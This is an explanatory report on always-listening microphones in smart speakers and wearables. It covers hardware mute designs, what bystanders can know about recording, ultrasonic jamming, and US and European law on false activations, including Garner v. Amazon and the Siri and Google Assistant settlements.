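One of the six designs combined the app with the visible plug. An instruction sent over the internet would unplug or reconnect the microphone. A person looking at the unplugged microphone would correctly believe it was off, but an intruder who took over the app could reconnect it a minute later. A visible gap is therefore a hardware mute only if software can't close it.

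The Privacy Hat has a similar weakness. *Making Privacy Graspable* (Tiefenau, Gerlitz and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an object that people place on top of an Echo Dot to mute it, so that anyone entering the room can see that the speaker is muted. In the prototype, a sensor detects the hat, and a small computer under the speaker triggers the Echo's own mute button through a soldered wire. The muting therefore depends on a program, and if that program crashed, the hat could sit on a speaker that was still listening.

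Four Echo users who discussed the idea wanted the hat to cover the speaker completely because this would feel more secure, although covering a microphone does little to stop sound. They also suggested putting muting stations around the room. Tiefenau and colleagues had left out remote control because they hoped that walking to the speaker would make people think about their privacy. Several people interviewed in 2017 had said that having to walk to the speaker was a reason not to mute it. The team planned a four-week trial in homes, with only the mute button for the first two weeks and a choice of button or hat for the next two. That trial could have shown whether people muted more often with the hat, which belief ratings and interviews cannot establish.

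Some add-ons try to block a speaker's microphone while keeping the speaker hands-free. Project Alias, a do-it-yourself device that Tiefenau and colleagues describe, sits on top of a speaker and plays white noise into it until someone says a wake word the owner has chosen. CNX Software's *Paranoid Mutes or Jams your Smart Speaker’s Microphone for Improved Privacy* describes a similar commercial product. One version presses the speaker's mute button, unmutes it when somebody says "Paranoid", and mutes it again after the command. Both add-ons need their own microphone that listens all the time, so an owner who can worry less about Amazon now has to trust the maker of the add-on.

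*Listen Only When Spoken To* (Mhaidli, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) proposed a speaker that responds only when somebody looks at it or speaks at a certain volume. This might follow the user's intent better than a wake word does, and it could prevent some false activations. But a speaker that responds to a raised voice has to measure quiet voices too, and people can't see what it does with that audio.

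| Design | Hands-free? | What people can see | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugging the speaker | No | The plug | That there is no battery |
| Candid Mic | No | An open or closed lid and a gap in the wires | That there is no hidden battery or second microphone |
| Slider with a visible plug | No | The plug in or out of its socket | That there is no other microphone |
| Privacy Hat | No | The hat | The program that detects it and the Echo's own mute |
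| Paranoid's button-pusher | Yes | The speaker's mute light | The add-on's microphone and the speaker's own mute |
| Waking by gaze or volume | Yes | Very little | The speaker's software |

All the hands-free designs leave something listening. A visible gap in its circuit can prove that a microphone is off, but only while the owner is willing to do without the microphone.

### A microphone from another company

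Several participants in the Candid Mic experiment said they would still distrust a microphone after inspecting it if they distrusted its maker. Do and colleagues concluded that a visible switch isn't enough for such people and called for a separation of interests, in which the party vouching for a control doesn't gain from the data.

The orange dot on an iPhone shows that an app is using the microphone. Apple controls the dot and another company usually makes the app, so Apple has little reason to hide what the app is doing. The dot still depends on software, but it offers more assurance than a smart speaker's mute light, where the same company controls both the light and the recording.

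Do and colleagues suggest selling smart speakers without any sensors. An owner would buy the speaker from Amazon, for example, and a microphone from another company that makes its money from hardware. Microphone makers could then compete on privacy. The owner could disconnect the microphone before a private conversation and leave the speaker playing music.

Google's alarm keypad contained an undisclosed microphone, so somebody would still have to check that the speaker had none. This check is much easier than the ones ordinary speakers need, because a laboratory could take the speaker apart and look for a microphone instead of having to work out what the software does with one. The separate microphone would need a similar inspection for hidden batteries, and its maker might later find its own uses for the data. Amazon would also still receive the recordings that people make on purpose.

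### Why these switches aren't in the shops

Candid Mic isn't ready to sell. It needs a radio transmitter and receiver that few homes have, and it probably wouldn't work in a dark bedroom. Most of these problems come from running the microphone on room light. A maker could keep the visible gap but power the microphone from a cable. The slider on the Home Assistant speaker already cuts power in a similar way inside the case, and a transparent window over the contacts would cost little. Closing a lid would no longer cut the power by blocking the light, but the device would be far more reliable.

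The commercial obstacles are probably larger. Few current customers use the mute button, so a maker might reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere. The people most likely to want a visible switch have often decided not to buy a speaker. Candid Mic's results suggest that such a switch could win some of them over, but the researchers measured confidence in the mute, not willingness to pay for it.

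Selling the microphone separately would be harder to justify to a company like Amazon. How well Alexa picks up speech would depend on another firm's hardware, and Amazon would lose requests whenever owners left the microphone disconnected.

Even some people with privacy concerns don't want a switch that is too obvious. One participant thought Candid Mic's open lid attracted too much attention and wanted a smart speaker to blend into the background.

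## What can a bystander know about someone else's device?

Owners chose the device, can check its settings and logs in an app, and are free to press its buttons. A dinner guest, housemate or cleaner may not know that the device exists, what its light means or whether it would be rude to touch it. An open lid or a bright light may be a visitor's only way to tell that a microphone is on, though the owner may find it too conspicuous.

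Research on better switches has often left out bystanders. Do and colleagues limit their 2026 design principles to devices that people own and operate, reasoning that nobody needs to build trust in a device they don't intend to use. But a smart speaker can pick up the voice of a guest who doesn't intend to use it.

### Nineteen people and two unfamiliar devices

In *Tangible Privacy*, Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 19 people about a Nest Cam home security camera and an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen and a camera. None had ever owned either device. They watched a promotional video for each one, handled the device, and tried to work out whether it was on or off. The researchers then described situations such as a doctor's visit with the device in the room. They avoided the word "privacy", but almost everyone raised the subject.

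Participants could tell when a device was on, but they weren't sure it was ever off. Many assumed it had a standby state in which it looked off but could still listen. A few said they would feel the case for warmth. Warmth might reveal whether a speaker has power, but a muted speaker stays warm too.

They interpreted the lights like traffic signals, with green for recording and red for stopped. On an Echo, red does mean the microphone is off. On the Nest Cam, it meant the light had a fault, and the camera might still be recording. Until August 2019, owners could also turn off the Nest Cam's light while the camera recorded. A guest who learned what the lights mean at one friend's house could therefore misread them at another's.

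A device's main purpose also misled people. Almost all participants objected to a Nest Cam in a bedroom, but only three objected to an Echo Show there, although both have a camera and a microphone. Ten wouldn't have minded an Echo Show in a bathroom. Nine would have, but only three of them mentioned privacy, and some of the others worried about damp. Participants often mistook microphones for loudspeakers, and one concluded that the Nest Cam had no microphone because they couldn't find a hole for it.

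Participants said that if they wanted privacy, they would play loud music, cover the device with a towel, leave the room, unplug the device or ask the friend who owned it to turn it off. Several mentioned breaking it, one with a baseball bat. They had many ideas for blocking a camera but few for blocking a microphone.

The study was small, 16 of the participants were between 18 and 24, and most of the situations were imaginary. It probably underestimates the problem in one respect, because the researchers showed people the devices and explained what they did. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a real visitor might never notice the devices.

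### Whose button is it?

A guest who recognizes an Echo and knows what its mute button does may still not feel free to press it. In a 2022 survey by Ahmad and colleagues, a visible plug that disconnected the microphone earned no more trust than an ordinary light. They suggest this could be because participants imagined being able to operate the mute themselves. Someone who has just moved the mute slider has less need of a plug that shows it worked than a visitor who can't touch the slider and has to rely entirely on what the device shows.

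The survey is also a weak guide to what strangers would understand, because all 261 participants had used voice assistants and 42.5% used one several times a day. Two of the six designs showed the microphone's state only in a phone app, which would not help a guest without the app.

*Foregrounding Bystanders as Stakeholders in Smart Home Product Design*, a summary of a research project, lists housemates, visitors and domestic employees among the people affected when someone installs a smart device. It describes their protection as limited by social norms and by whether product teams choose to offer them any options. Unlike a visitor, who can leave after a few hours, a housemate can't keep avoiding the living room. A nanny or cleaner would have to ask their employer about the microphone, and the employer may be able to replay what it recorded.

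Living with a device doesn't necessarily give people control over it. Ahmad and colleagues cite research in which the main users of voice assistants often restricted and checked other family members' use of them. They also cite a study by Oulasvirta and colleagues in which people under surveillance were anxious about the cameras at first but gradually got used to them. A housemate who has stopped complaining may therefore have got used to the microphone without agreeing to it.

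*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined English-language privacy policies from major brands and found that they typically mention bystanders, if at all, only in obscure disclaimers intended to make the owner responsible for them. The policies contained almost no warnings or practical advice on how an owner should meet that responsibility. Some bystanders have turned to wiretap law, but they can't bring a claim until they find out that a device recorded them.

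### The light on a pair of glasses

Bystanders have the same problem with wearables, but in places where nobody expects a device. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses look much like ordinary ones and have a small white light on the front that comes on while they record. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about wearing such devices, reports that users found the light hard to notice by day and easier to see at night. Many bystanders didn't know what it was for, partly because it isn't the blinking red light people associate with recording. One user liked how "sneaky" the glasses were, because his fiancée disliked being photographed with a phone but didn't notice when he used the glasses.

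*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research on these products, describes similar reports from 15 wearers. They said that glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity could keep other people from noticing or understanding the light, leaving the wearers to explain it. The survey notes that this evidence comes from wearers and doesn't measure how many bystanders notice the light. Wearers can't count the strangers who never looked up, so the share of bystanders who miss the light could be higher than these accounts suggest.

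Some wearers cover or disable the recording light on Meta's glasses. In response, Meta designed the glasses not to record when they detect that the light is covered, but one YouTube user reported that covering it didn't prevent recording.

Even a bystander who understands the light can't tell from it what happens to the recording afterwards. Photos and videos go to the wearer's phone, and the wearer decides who else sees them. In April 2025, Meta told owners that it would store recordings of their voice requests by default and that they could delete these recordings but no longer opt out of storage. A bystander talking in the background of a request has no account through which to find or delete the recording.

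### Pendants and pins

A pendant or pin that records only sound still works under a scarf or jacket, which muffles speech a little but hides the device's light completely. Nobody appears to have published a test of how many people notice the light on one of these devices. The results for glasses probably overstate how many would, because people in a conversation look at each other's faces more than at each other's collars.

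Makers differ in what they keep. When Amazon agreed to buy Bee in 2025, Bee said it didn't save audio from its wearable, although its app kept what the assistant had learned from conversations. The lack of audio may not matter much to someone who has mentioned her pregnancy to a colleague if the colleague's app still contains the note "she is pregnant".

The Humane AI Pin, which went on sale in 2024 and shut down in 2025, had no wake word. The wearer touched it to start a request, and a "Trust Light" came on while its microphone or camera was in use. This design gives people nearby a gesture to notice as well as a light, and speech can't activate the device by accident. But bystanders learn much less from a touch on a device meant to record all day, since one touch at breakfast could start a recording that continues through lunch with someone else.

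### A watch that takes notes

Apple announced the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 on September 9, 2026, and began selling them nine days later, according to Money Talks News' *How to Turn Off the New ‘Always Listening’ Feature on Apple Watches* (2026). Both watches have a group of features called Audio Intelligence that process sound from the watch's surroundings. Wearers have to turn on each feature. The table summarizes Apple's description of the features.

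| Feature | What it does | Signal to people nearby | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound Recognition | Alerts the wearer to sirens, alarms and doorbells | None listed | No audio |
| Music Recognition | Names the song that is playing | None listed | No audio; Shazam may receive an acoustic signature of the song |
| Live Rewind | Shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text | A chime, an animation and a microphone symbol | Text that disappears about 30 seconds after the screen dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it |
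| Siri Recap | Summarizes the wearer's conversations | None listed | A summary, which the wearer can set to delete itself within seven days or can save |

Live Rewind and Siri Recap were not ready at launch. Snell (2026) reported in *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* that they appeared on November 3 in a developer test version of the watch's software.

Live Rewind gives bystanders the stronger signal. When the wearer presses the watch's crown twice, the watch chimes, even if it is in silent mode or connected to headphones. But the chime comes after the speech it applies to. According to Apple's privacy paper, as quoted by 9to5Mac, sound flows constantly into a protected buffer, where new audio replaces old. The buffer holds 15 seconds of sound, or about 37 words at 150 words a minute, which is about 30 times as long as an Echo's half-second pre-roll.

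Nick Heer, a critic quoted in *Audio Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026), had the impression that Live Rewind always runs in the background and gives notice only when the wearer asks for the text. Apple says the feature doesn't transcribe anything until the wearer presses the crown. Both descriptions fit the design, so the old disagreement about whether a short buffer counts as recording applies here too.

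Siri Recap gives the wearer much more notice than anyone else. Wearers can switch it on by hand or schedule it by time and place, such as "only at work", and the watch notifies them when a scheduled session starts or stops. Apple mentions no chime or light to alert the people they are talking to. Instead, it advises wearers to "consider those around you where conversations might be private or sensitive".

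Apple did put a lot of work into limiting what the feature keeps. A conversation passes through these steps:

1. The watch checks whether the sound is a conversation that the wearer seems to be part of.
2. A part of its chip that the operating system can't access encrypts the audio and sends it to the wearer's iPhone.
3. A similar protected part of the iPhone turns the audio into text and condenses it to less than half its length.
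4. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers filter and summarize the text without storing it.
5. The summary returns to the iPhone and the watch.

Apple says that nobody, including the wearer, can access the audio, and that there is therefore no recording to share or hand over if somebody demands one. The summary doesn't label speakers, and a filter removes details such as financial data and government ID numbers. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), based on two weeks of testing, concluded that these safeguards made the feature less useful, which at least suggests that they have some effect.

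Most of these protections keep the conversation from Apple and from intruders. A bystander may be more worried about the wearer, who receives the summary and can save it or export it to another app. Leaving out the speakers' names does little to protect the bystander in a two-person conversation, since the wearer knows who the other person was. Deleting the audio also has a drawback for the bystander. Apple warns that summaries may be inaccurate, and if one attributes a promise to someone who never made it, there is no recording to check it against.

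The conversation check also has limits. In one of Apple's examples, the watch would summarize a lecture in a quiet room even though the wearer never speaks. The wearer must be an adult to use Siri Recap, but the feature could presumably still summarize their conversation with a child.

### Asking, chimes, signs and phone alerts

The possible remedies differ mainly in whose cooperation they need and whether they help someone who doesn't know the device is there.

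| Remedy | Who has to cooperate | Does it help someone unaware of the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the owner | The owner | No |
| Press-to-record | The maker and the owner | Only if they see the press or the light |
| Audible signal | The maker | Yes, if they hear and recognize it |
| Alert on nearby phones | The device's maker and phone companies | Yes, if they carry a suitable phone |
| Venue rule | The venue and its visitors | Yes, if people obey it |
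| Wearable jammer | Nobody else | Yes, if the wearer happens to have it on and it works |

Asking the host is the easiest remedy and often the best one among friends. It works better when the guest asks for something visible, such as moving a watch to another room or unplugging a speaker, because anybody can check that it was done. If the host instead turns off Siri Recap, the watch looks the same as before. The host may also make an honest mistake, such as muting only one of two speakers.

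Unlike a light, an audible signal reaches blind people and people who aren't looking at the device. It doesn't work for deaf people or in loud places, and a stranger has to know what the sound means. A single chime suits Live Rewind, which handles one short stretch of speech. For a feature that runs all day, a chime at the start wouldn't reach anyone who joined the conversation later, and repeating it every minute would mean 60 chimes in an hour-long meeting.

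With phone alerts, the device would broadcast a short Bluetooth message, such as "wearable, microphone recording", and phones in range would display it. Since 2024, iPhones and Android phones have similarly warned people when an unknown location tracker seems to be traveling with them. Those warnings can wait until a tracker has stayed close for a while, which filters out most trackers carried by passing strangers. A microphone alert would have to appear within seconds to be useful, so it would go off far more often, and most people in a full train carriage would soon ignore it. Bluetooth also passes through walls, so a phone might show an alert for a neighbor's speaker.

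A message broadcast by the device would come from its own software, so an intruder could suppress or fake it as easily as a software-controlled light. Attestation could make the message harder to fake, but a device that sends nothing would still go unnoticed. The broadcasts would also reduce owners' privacy, because a stranger could use them to find out who is wearing an expensive device or to follow that person. In 2020, Carnegie Mellon University tried a different approach with an app called IoT Assistant, which lists nearby devices that somebody has registered.

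Bystanders could instead broadcast their privacy preferences. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes BystandARIA, a prototype in which a bystander's LED flickers in a pattern that the wearer's camera can decode. The software uses the pattern to decide whether to blur that person's face, but it does not protect their voice. In controlled tests, the prototype detected the signals with 85% accuracy and took 50 milliseconds per frame. Lighting, distance and movement affected the results. Even with perfect detection, bystanders would have to wear a light to get privacy and rely on the software in somebody else's glasses to follow the signal.

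Venue rules leave the decision about recording to whoever runs the place. In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), Glenn Fleishman describes a gym whose signs forbid live streaming and ask people who film their own exercises to keep others out of their sight lines. That is a sensible rule for cameras, but a microphone can record people who are out of view. Staff also can't see whether a watch is taking notes, though they can see a phone on a tripod. A ban on wearing certain devices would be easier to enforce than a ban on using one of their features, but few gyms would want to ban watches. Fleishman thinks the need to warn wearers at all is a sign that Apple shouldn't have released the listening features in this form.

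### Jamming the microphone

A jammer is the only remedy in the table that needs nobody else's cooperation. The inaudible kind relies on a flaw in microphones. An ideal microphone's output would be proportional to the sound that reaches it, but real ones add a small distortion, roughly

output = a × input + b × input².

If the input contains two tones, the squared term produces a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. People can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz, so a jammer can play tones at 25 and 24 kHz without anybody noticing. Inside the microphone they create

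25 kHz − 24 kHz = 1 kHz,

which is in the range of speech. By varying the ultrasound, a jammer can fill that range with noise that exists only in the recording.

Do and colleagues describe several devices that use noise to block microphones. Roy and colleagues showed that inaudible sound could jam an unauthorized microphone. Chen and colleagues built a wrist-worn jammer with several ultrasonic emitters to cover all directions. Sun and colleagues built an accessory that jams a smart speaker continuously until somebody says the wake word. Project Alias works similarly, playing white noise into the speaker. A guest could wear the wrist jammer to dinner, but the last two devices go on or beside the speaker, so in practice they are for owners.

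In the tests that Do and colleagues cite, whether speech got through depended on the type of microphone and the direction of the jamming sound. A bystander usually doesn't know what microphone the device has or exactly where it is. Ultrasound travels in fairly narrow beams, and a person or a piece of furniture can block it.

Wearers can't hear when an ultrasonic jammer fails, so they might test it by recording a few sentences on a phone. That would show whether it jams the phone, but not whether it jams a smart speaker across the room, which may have a different kind of microphone and receive the ultrasound at a different angle.

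Audible noise, such as the loud music some people planned to play, is at least easy to notice. How well it works depends on where it comes from. Tung and colleagues masked a person's speech with noise and then removed the noise at the receiving end, which is possible when the receiver has a copy of the noise. A smart speaker has a copy of the audio it is playing and subtracts it to detect requests over its own music. Music from a radio would therefore hide a guest's secret from Alexa better than a loud song played by Alexa itself.

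Jammers also affect people who haven't agreed to them. A jammer that disables every microphone in range could disrupt another guest's phone call, prevent someone from calling for help, and perhaps interfere with a hearing aid.

### What the signals cost the wearer

Owners have good reasons to resist constant signals. People covered the light on their Sonos speakers because it kept them awake, and they would soon stop using a device that beeped throughout every conversation. Wearers of camera glasses already complain of having to explain themselves. Matt Evans of TechRadar, whom Tsai also quotes, expects that Apple Watch wearers could face some of the same hostility as wearers of Meta's glasses. A signal that attracts attention could make that hostility worse for someone who is only checking the time.

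Rules to protect bystanders would be hardest on people who depend on the device. Sound Recognition listens for as long as it is on, and Apple describes it as especially useful to people who are deaf or hard of hearing. On a watch, it can alert them to a siren or a doorbell when their phone isn't with them. If every active microphone had to chime, the sound would reveal the owner's disability all day. A rule letting guests have every microphone turned off would leave the owner without fire alarm alerts.

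Makers can reduce this conflict by letting people turn off one use of a microphone without turning off the others. Sound Recognition doesn't need to store what people say, and Apple gives it a separate setting from Siri Recap. A deaf host could turn off the summaries for the evening and still know when someone rings the doorbell. The guests would have to trust the host that the summaries were off, because the watch doesn't show them which features are on.

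## What does the law require makers to guarantee?

In the US, most lawsuits over always-listening assistants rely on two kinds of law. Consumer-deception law forbids companies to mislead people about what they sell. Wiretap law forbids intercepting or recording private conversations without consent. Federal wiretap law requires consent from only one of the people talking, but some states, including California, require it from everyone.

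A false activation can lead to both deception and wiretap claims. Suppose a maker says its speaker sends audio only after the wake word, but the speaker sends part of a family argument because somebody said "a lesson". The maker's statement was wrong that time, but a deception claim would depend mainly on what the maker disclosed, since it may have warned elsewhere that such mistakes happen. The speaker also recorded a private conversation, though nobody at the company chose to record it, so a wiretap claim would depend mainly on who consented and what the maker intended.

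### Garner v. Amazon, 2021 to 2025

Kaeli Garner sued Amazon in June 2021 over recordings from Alexa devices. The plaintiffs included people who had registered a device and people who lived with one registered by someone else. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022), Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the registered users' wiretap claims in May 2022 because they had consented to the recording. The registered users still had a deception claim.

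On July 7, 2025, Lasnik let the registrants pursue that claim as a class. Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms representing them, describes the class as nationwide on its page *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*. The whole class could sue under one state's law, the Washington Consumer Protection Act, because everyone who registers a device accepts terms specifying Washington law.

Lasnik refused to certify a class of non-registrants. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) explains that the non-registrants had offered no way to work out how many unauthorized recordings Amazon had made of each person, so nobody could calculate damages. It's hard to see how they could have. A non-registrant has no account to search, and a four-second clip doesn't identify the people speaking. Much of bystanders' complaint is that they can't find out what a device recorded,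 and this also prevented them from suing as a group.

Amazon soon asked a federal appeals court to review the class of registrants. It argued that the class covered every registrant who might have been recorded, including people with no right to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025).

### Why disclosure defeated the deception claim

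On March 31, 2026, Judge Lasnik of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the named plaintiffs' deception claim. According to his order, a private plaintiff suing under the Washington act must prove that an unfair or deceptive practice occurred in trade, affected the public interest, and caused injury to the plaintiff's business or property. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, only that the "net impression" could mislead a substantial part of the public.

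The plaintiffs said Amazon had not disclosed that its devices wake by mistake, or how often. Lasnik answered that Amazon disclosed the mistakes when people registered a device, and that it had told customers nothing about their frequency that would be misleading without a number. The plaintiffs also objected to the pre-roll. Amazon had stated in its FAQs since 2014 that a recording would include "a few seconds of audio before the wake word", which is more than the half second researchers later measured on an Echo. Lasnik accepted that a company could bury a warning where most buyers would miss it, but he found these FAQs clear and easy to reach.

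On two other points, he assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had misled people. One was its disclosure, for part of the period, that it kept and used recordings from false wakes and that people might review them. The other was its promise to delete recordings on request. The claim still failed, because the plaintiffs couldn't connect either one to an injury:

- Amazon produced evidence, which the plaintiffs didn't dispute, that no human reviewer had heard the false wakes on their accounts.
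- None of the plaintiffs said they had ever tried to delete a recording.
- They argued that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying for it. Lasnik assumed that this was an injury, but they had no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading, so those disclosures couldn't have caused it.

The FAQs helped Amazon even though the plaintiffs hadn't shown that they had read them, and the same lack of evidence defeated the rest of their case. The two results are legally consistent, since the first question is about the public and the second is about the person suing. In practice, though, pages that few customers open give a maker a good deal of protection. Claims about deletion are also hard to bring, because customers who never ask Amazon to delete a recording have no injury, and those who do ask usually can't find out whether Amazon deleted it.

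The ruling gives makers a reason to disclose false activations but little reason to reduce them. A speaker that woke by mistake ten times as often as Amazon's average would do so about 24 times a month, which is less than once a day. Lasnik read Amazon's explanation as covering daily false activations in some homes, so the same explanation might well have protected the maker of such a speaker.

The plaintiffs asked Lasnik on April 15 to reinstate the class's claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about how clearly Amazon disclosed accidental activations. Amazon opposed the request on May 15, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. Lasnik appears not to have ruled by early December.

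### People who never accepted the terms

Amazon did less well against people who hadn't registered a device. The outcome depended on each person's part in setting up the speaker.

| Plaintiff | Who registered the device | Wiretap claims after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaeli Garner and Ronald Johnson | Each had registered one | Dismissed |
| Michael McNealy, New Hampshire | His wife, on his behalf | Dismissed |
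| Lorlie Tesoriero, Washington | Her husband | State claim continues for false wakes before the lawsuit; federal claim continues for false wakes |
| Ricky Babani, Florida | Someone else | State and federal claims continue |
| Caron Watkins, Maryland | Someone else | State and federal claims continue |

McNealy bought the first device with his wife, let her use his name for anything to do with electronics, and asked for particular functions, which she programmed. Lasnik decided that his wife had acted as his agent, so her acceptance of the terms bound him too. Tesoriero said only that she wasn't technically minded and left such things to her husband. She might have meant that she authorized him to accept terms for her, or only that he opened the box.

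Amazon also wrote its terms to cover anyone else who uses Alexa under the registrant's account. Lasnik rejected the idea that this binds those other users. Using an appliance someone else bought doesn't show that a person knows about the contract, and these plaintiffs relied on wiretap statutes, which protect them whether or not a contract exists.

Amazon then argued that Tesoriero had consented by living with Alexa and using it. It relied on a Washington case in which the state's supreme court held that a man had agreed to have his emails and chat messages recorded, since email works only by making a recording and the chat software had warned him. Lasnik applied this reasoning to the commands Tesoriero gave Alexa on purpose, but not to false wakes, because a person talking to a spouse across the kitchen isn't using any technology.

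Lasnik held, however, that she had consented to the recordings from the day she sued, because by then she plainly knew about false wakes and she kept living near the device and using it. This makes some sense, since people who know of a risk and keep using a product can fairly be said to accept it. But it means that a housemate in Washington has a stronger claim the less they know. Someone who reads about false activations and then asks Alexa for the weather may lose the right to complain about the next one, and moving out to avoid the speaker is a lot to ask.

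Amazon also argued that false wakes are too short or too garbled to count as "private conversations". Lasnik thought this argument had some merit, because Washington courts have excluded recordings that consist mainly of unintelligible sound. But he wouldn't apply it to every false wake, and said someone would have to examine the recordings one at a time. Many of the one- or two-second clips that Amazon's servers reject might then fall outside the statute, while ten seconds of a quarrel probably wouldn't.

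Babani's and Watkins's state claims survived on narrower grounds, because Amazon had relied on its argument about Washington law and hadn't separately analyzed the Florida or Maryland statutes. We can therefore infer little from their survival about whether false wakes break the law in those states.

### Can a company intend a mistake?

The federal wiretap act allows Amazon to record a command to Alexa, because Amazon is a party to that communication. In a false wake, the people talking aren't talking to Amazon. But the act prohibits only intentional interception, and Amazon argued that it doesn't intercept these conversations intentionally.

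Lasnik left the question of intent to the jury or judge at trial. He pointed out that Amazon had sold recording devices for people's homes while knowing that about one recording in a hundred was a false wake.

Amazon can reasonably argue that it doesn't intentionally intercept private conversations. It knows that its speakers will record some, but it doesn't know which, and it runs a second check on its servers partly to cut those recordings short. Similarly, a carmaker knows that some of its cars will hit pedestrians but doesn't intend them to. When Congress made "intentionally" the test in 1986, the Senate committee's report explained that the interception had to be a person's conscious objective, which also supports Amazon's argument.

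The plaintiffs can answer that whoever sets the threshold chooses how many private conversations the company will record in order to miss fewer requests. A carmaker gains nothing from a collision, while Amazon has said that it uses data from customers' devices to improve wake-word detection. If a jury accepted this argument, internal documents about where engineers set the threshold and why would matter more than anything on a public help page. If the jury rejected it, a maker could know its error rate precisely and face no federal wiretap liability for errors at that rate.

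### Two settlements

Apple and Google both settled before a jury considered such questions. The plaintiffs in *Lopez v. Apple*, which began in August 2019, alleged that Siri had activated by accident and recorded private conversations, and that Apple had shared recordings with contractors. Some also said they had seen advertisements for things they had only talked about. Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data for advertising, but agreed to pay $95 million.

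The Siri settlement covered people in the US who had owned or bought a device with Siri between September 17, 2014 and the end of 2024, and whose private conversations Apple had obtained through an unintended activation. They could claim up to $20 per device for as many as five devices if they swore that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation. Apple hadn't let people replay their recordings, so anyone who hadn't noticed an activation at the time had no basis for swearing to one. Apple also agreed to confirm that it had deleted Siri recordings from before October 2019, which customers would have to take on trust.

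The Google case began in July 2019. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) describes allegations that devices with Google Assistant recorded people who hadn't said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, and that Google sent such recordings to outside contractors without consent. The plaintiffs also alleged that the devices could activate to collect data for improving speech recognition, or in response to sounds such as breaking glass. Google denied wrongdoing. In February 2025 it asked the judge to reject the buyers' claims before trial, and the parties settled for $68 million.

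Judge Beth Labson Freeman held the final hearing on October 1, 2026 and approved the settlement on October 13, overruling seven objections. About 1.49 million people had filed claims. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million, plus $1 million in costs, which leaves an average of

($68 million − $22.7 million − $1 million) ÷ 1.49 million ≈ $30

per claim, before the cost of running the settlement. Freeman still had to enter a formal judgment before anyone could be paid.

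Rijo reports that people who bought a Google device can expect about $18 to $56, while people whose conversations the Assistant recorded by mistake can expect about $2 to $10, even though the recording is the invasion of privacy. During the lawsuit, the court had certified only the buyers as a class, for breach of contract and unfair competition, and had refused to certify the users with mistaken recordings. It is much easier to prove who bought a speaker than who was recorded by one. In the Amazon case, too, registrants had been certified as a class and non-registrants had not.

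Neither settlement resolved whether a false activation is an illegal interception. A maker can treat the payments as a cost of doing business. For Google, $68 million is a small cost, though it would also have paid for seven years of litigation, including three failed attempts to have the case dismissed.

### Europe asks for a legal basis

European law, by contrast, requires a company that processes personal data to have a legal basis for each purpose, such as consent. Telling people about a practice isn't enough by itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this rule to voice assistants in guidelines from July 2021. The guidelines explain how those regulators read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the older e-Privacy Directive, but they aren't a statute themselves.

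The directive requires consent before a company stores or reads information on a person's device. An exception covers what is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. The maker can therefore process a request for the weather without separate consent, but it needs consent to use the same recording for another purpose, such as building a profile of the person.

When an assistant activates by mistake, nobody has requested anything. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), it is "highly unlikely" that the exception applies or that an accidental activation amounts to valid consent. A company that learns of a false activation, through human or automated review, should check that it has a legal basis for each use of the audio and otherwise delete it.

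That duty could cover a lot of recordings. Cloud verification is an automated review, so each time the servers reject a wake word, the company arguably learns that its device recorded someone by accident. But Amazon has said in its American FAQs since at least 2019 that it keeps false wakes, like other recordings, until the customer deletes them. A company doing that in Europe would need a legal basis other than the consent of people who didn't know the device was listening. The duty doesn't cover mistakes that the servers also miss, since the company may never learn of them.

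The EDPB also acknowledges that makers tend to set a low threshold on the device, "over-detecting" the wake word in the home, and leave the stricter check to the server. The guidelines don't forbid this. They call for an acceptable compromise between the two kinds of error but don't give a number. This describes the industry in general and doesn't show what Amazon intended, but it suggests that some false activations are an expected result of a design decision.

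The guidelines cover people without accounts in more detail than American law does. They distinguish registered users, non-registered users who knowingly talk to someone else's assistant, and accidental users, who may not know that they have addressed it. If the owner has changed the wake word to "Computer", a visitor who mentions a computer could become an accidental user without any technical fault. Because consent has to be tied to a particular person, the EDPB says companies should use non-registered people's data only to carry out their requests. If a guest asks for a song, for example, the company should not use the recording to train its next model.

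Leaving guests out of the training data is hard in practice, because the device has to distinguish their voices from the household's. Recognizing people by voice means processing biometric data, for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions. A maker could avoid the problem by treating every unrecognized voice as a guest's, or by using recordings from the home only if somebody deliberately donates them. The guidelines also recommend filtering out other voices and background noise where possible.

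Under the GDPR, Tesoriero's decision to keep living with a speaker wouldn't count as consent, because consent requires an unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. She would still have had trouble finding out what the speaker recorded. Housemates can't demand a company's records as regulators can, so they depend on a regulator deciding to investigate.

### Bills that would require a light

US deception and wiretap laws don't require a mute button or a recording light. According to Android Authority's *Lawmakers push for mandatory smart glasses recording lights*, the US had no national rule as of June 2026 requiring wearable recorders to have a light or other indicator. Several states have considered such a rule, mostly because of smart glasses.

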